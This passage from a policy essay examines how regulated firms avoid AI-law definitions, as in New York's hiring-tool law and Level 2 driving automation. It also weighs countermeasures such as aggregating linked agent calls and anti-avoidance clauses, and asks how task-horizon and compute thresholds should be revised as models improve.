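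Suppose a tool's score counts for 40 percent of a hiring decision, and an interview and a reference count for 30 percent each. The law applies, because the score has the most weight. If the employer merged the interview and the reference into an "overall assessment" worth 60 percent, it would still hire the same people, but the score would no longer outweigh every other criterion, and the employer could argue that the law doesn't apply.

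*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Another employer had published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not the kind the law covered.

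These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have emailed their notices after people applied. The sample also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation because they don't know whether the law applies. Law360, a legal news service, quotes the lawyer Reid Skibell as saying that an employer can "sort of unilaterally opt out" of the law.

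The city's own checks were not much better. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, covering July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Enforcement depended on complaints, yet 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. That department has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools.

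A law on agents would have the same weakness if its scope depended on how a company described its own process, for example whether an agent "substantially" replaced a person's judgment. It could also repeat the mistake of giving duties to people who lack the information to carry them out. *Null Compliance* points out that the law binds employers, who mostly rent their tools, and that neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's software or training data. A shop that rents an agent is in a similar position.

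The comparison is weaker for definitions based on tool access, because an agent's permission to send payments is usually recorded, while the weight a manager gives to a score may not be. An inspector with the power to demand the record can check it. *Null Compliance* reports that New York's law gave the city no power to investigate on its own initiative, so the law's poor results are partly evidence against weak enforcement, not only against a vague definition.

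### Driver assistance at Level 2

On SAE International's scale of driving automation, a driver has to supervise a Level 2 system but not a Level 3 one. California's permit rules for testing autonomous vehicles apply only at Level 3 and above, so a manufacturer can avoid them by requiring drivers to supervise the system, however well the car drives.

Uber tried a version of this argument in December 2016, when it began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. It said it didn't need one because an employee in each car monitored the driving. Within about a week, the state revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. Uber obtained a permit the following March.

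Tesla had more success in 2020, when it told California officials that its software for driving on city streets, sold as "Full Self-Driving", was a Level 2 system because drivers had to supervise it. Tesla therefore did not have to report to the state how often drivers took over. It may have had good reasons for the classification besides avoiding paperwork, since the software made mistakes and drivers needed to watch it. Staying at Level 2 is evidence that a manufacturer is avoiding the rules only if it doesn't really expect drivers to supervise.

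In 2021 the federal road safety regulator responded by ordering manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as more automated ones. They reported 392 Level 2 crashes in about ten months, 273 of them in Teslas. A reporting duty that began at Level 3 would have missed all of these. The figures don't show that Teslas were less safe, because Tesla had many more such cars on the road than other manufacturers and collected crash data automatically.

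Developers of AI agents could likewise keep a formal approval step while their systems became more capable. They could probably do this more easily than carmakers, because a driver is in the car and has her own safety to think about. Someone approving an agent's actions may be doing other work, and a mistake may hurt only a stranger. However, a regulator can test an agent's approver by planting dangerous requests, whereas creating dangers to test drivers on a public road would be reckless.

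### Countermeasures and their costs

The natural response to splitting is to count linked systems together. US law requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, and a bank must add up a customer's same-day transactions if it knows they belong together. A rule for agents could do the same for calls that share a goal and a memory file. If it added up all linked calls within any eight-hour period, the company with 32 half-hour calls could run only two per period without exceeding one hour, so its 16-hour job would take about five days.

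The drafter has to define the link carefully. Almost all software exchanges data with other software, so a rule that counted any connection would treat much of the internet as one system. The June text of SB 1106 covered combinations, but only those with "other agentic artificial intelligence", which made it circular. A better rule would count any software that works towards the same goal using shared memory or accounts. Like the banking rule, it could also count only links that the company knows about or could easily discover. Companies would still have to keep records of which calls belonged together.

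If regulators judge a product by its foreseeable use, they can take into account tools that customers add later. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", including misuse that results from interaction with other systems. Under a similar test, a planning program that came with instructions for connecting it to a bank account would count as able to make payments.

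Taken literally, however, this test would cover nearly every language model, since somebody will foreseeably connect each one to a shell. It would most burden people who release open-weight models, because they can't control what others do with them. The drafter could limit the test to uses that the developer advertises, documents or knows to be common, and make whoever assembles any other combination responsible for it.

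Anti-avoidance clauses apply to methods that nobody has thought of yet. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, forbids companies from splitting up their services to stay below its thresholds. Such clauses are hard to enforce if officials have to prove what someone was thinking. In 1994 the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had divided his cash payments on a gambling debt, because prosecutors had not proved he knew that dividing them was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year.

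An anti-avoidance clause for agents must also allow the changes that the law is meant to encourage. A company that removes its agent's shell access to escape a testing duty has made the agent safer, but one that moves the shell to a subsidiary, which runs whatever commands the agent sends, has not. The clause could therefore disregard any rearrangement that leaves a system able to do the same things to other people with no more supervision than before. Officials could check this without investigating motives. Companies would still have less certainty than under a plain rule, because they would have to predict how an official would compare the old and new arrangements.

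Finally, a regulator could have the power to designate particular systems, as the European Commission can with models below the AI Act's computation threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page says the Commission may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. With such a power in place, companies would have little reason to design products to fall just under a limit.

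Designation takes time and staff. In September 2023 the Commission began examining whether to designate Apple's iPadOS under the Digital Markets Act, although iPadOS had fewer users than the Act's threshold. It designated iPadOS in April 2024, nearly eight months later. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the Commission gained the power to demand access to advanced models. If each assessment occupied four people for two months, the unit could complete 54 a year. That might be enough for the most advanced models, but not for thousands of products built on them.

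Used together, these measures would turn a definition back into something close to a standard. It makes sense to save the vaguer measures for duties where avoidance would be dangerous. An inventory needs little protection against avoidance, because a company usually gains almost nothing by leaving a system off it.

### How quickly a threshold is reached

A fixed limit also becomes outdated as systems improve. If a law sets a task-horizon threshold at four times the current best, the best system reaches it after two doublings, which takes eight months if horizons double every four months and 14 months if they double every seven. METR's January 2026 estimates of the doubling time vary with the period they cover.

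| Period of METR's data | Doubling time | Time until the best system reaches four times the starting horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | about 13 months |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | about 9 months |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | about 6 months |

Progress seems to have sped up, so a drafter planning a review should give more weight to the recent figures, though they are based on fewer models. The date also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which would put the date more than two months later. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that stronger testers working on the harder tasks had biased the doubling time.

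Even people who follow the subject closely can set a limit too low. On 14 January, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest measured horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March the estimate for a new model was about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. A legislator who had chosen a 20-hour limit in January, expecting it to last the year, would have had reason to doubt that by early March.

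That legislator would also have had trouble telling when a model crossed the limit, because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November update. If a threshold is set well above the capabilities of current systems, there may be no way to measure when a model crosses it.

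Progress in one kind of work doesn't reliably show when limits for another kind need to change. Naam argues that the horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's trend would suggest. If a regulator raised every limit in line with the software trend, the limit for office agents might soon be too high to cover anything. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty, so multiplying a limit by the same number each year would not keep it equally demanding either.

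Whether a threshold needs to move depends on why the legislator chose it. If it was set at an eight-hour horizon because that is enough to break into a typical hospital's network, it should stay there until hospitals improve their defences, even if every model on the market eventually passes it. If it was meant to select only the few most capable models for examination, it has to rise as models improve, or the regulator will have more models than its staff can examine.

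Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations within months. That is a reason to raise the threshold if the European Commission wants to concentrate on the most advanced models. But better training methods also let developers get the same abilities from less computation, which is a reason to lower it, because a model below the threshold may become as dangerous as one that used to be above it. The Commission needs to decide what the threshold is for before it can decide which way to move it.

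### Ways to revise a definition

Changing a statute is slow. The European Commission published its draft of the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the AI Act, on 19 November 2025, according to *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the proposal. The European Parliament and Council's final version (2026) is dated 8 July, 231 days later, which is quick for EU legislation. If the draft had set a task-horizon threshold at four times the level of the best system at the time, a system would have reached it about a month after 8 July with a doubling time of 131 days, and nearly two months before 8 July with a doubling time of 89 days.

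One solution is to put a stable core in the statute and the details in a technical annex that a regulator can change. The core might cover AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, while the annex lists the tools, permissions and thresholds that trigger each duty. The AI Act has a similar arrangement for its threshold on training computation. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission makes under powers given to it by legislators. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.

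A regulator with the power to revise a threshold may not use it. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but by April it had not committed to doing so. The same report describes a tension between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable. A company that has just spent a year preparing for one threshold will not want to prepare for another. An annex should therefore come with a timetable and a notice period. The statute should also prevent the regulator from using the annex to create new duties, because otherwise the most important political choices could end up in a document that few people outside the industry read.

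Expiry dates force legislators to decide whether to keep a rule. California's duty to report its inventory of automated decision systems to the legislature lapses on 1 January 2029 unless legislators renew it. This works reasonably well for a report, because people can see whether anyone has been reading it. Letting a general definition expire would be riskier. California's definition of "artificial intelligence" appears in 13 sections of its codes, and if it lapsed, all 13 would contain an undefined term. A safer approach is to put the expiry date on a threshold and keep the old figure in force until a new one replaces it. Companies that benefit from an outdated figure would then have a reason to delay, so the regulator should have to explain publicly why it missed the date.

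A review after each serious incident provides information that nobody had when the statute was written. The federal order on Level 2 crashes gave the regulator this kind of information about cars that other rules didn't cover. After an incident involving an agent, a regulator could publish within 90 days whether the definition covered the system and whether the company had structured the product to avoid it. But these reviews can lead to a broader definition after every frightening story, and they won't show when a threshold has become too low, since covering harmless systems rarely causes an incident.

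Scheduled reviews can correct errors in both directions. With a doubling time of 131 days, a threshold set at four times the current best would need review within about nine months, and preferably after four or five, to leave time to change it. A regulator could keep to that schedule for an annex, but a legislature could hardly do so for a statute. Permissions to send payments or delete records need less frequent review, because a better model doesn't change what those permissions allow. If the core were based on these permissions and the annex contained the capability measures, the legislature would have fewer numbers to revise.
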